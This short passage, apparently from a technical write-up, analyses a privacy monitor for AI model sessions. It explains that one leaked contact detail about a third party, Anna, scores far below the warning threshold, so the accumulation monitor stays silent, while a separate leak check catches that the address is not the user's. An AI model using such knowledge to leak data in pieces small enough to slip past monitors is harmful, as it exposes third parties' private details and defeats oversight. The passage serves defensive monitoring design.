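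The session looks normal because it is normal. With six equally weighted attributes, a single contact detail raises the accumulation score to 0.005, while the suggested threshold for a warning is 0.20. The monitor would therefore not react until the session contained several more facts about Anna. The leak check, however, can detect that the address isn't Ben's using only the response and his account.
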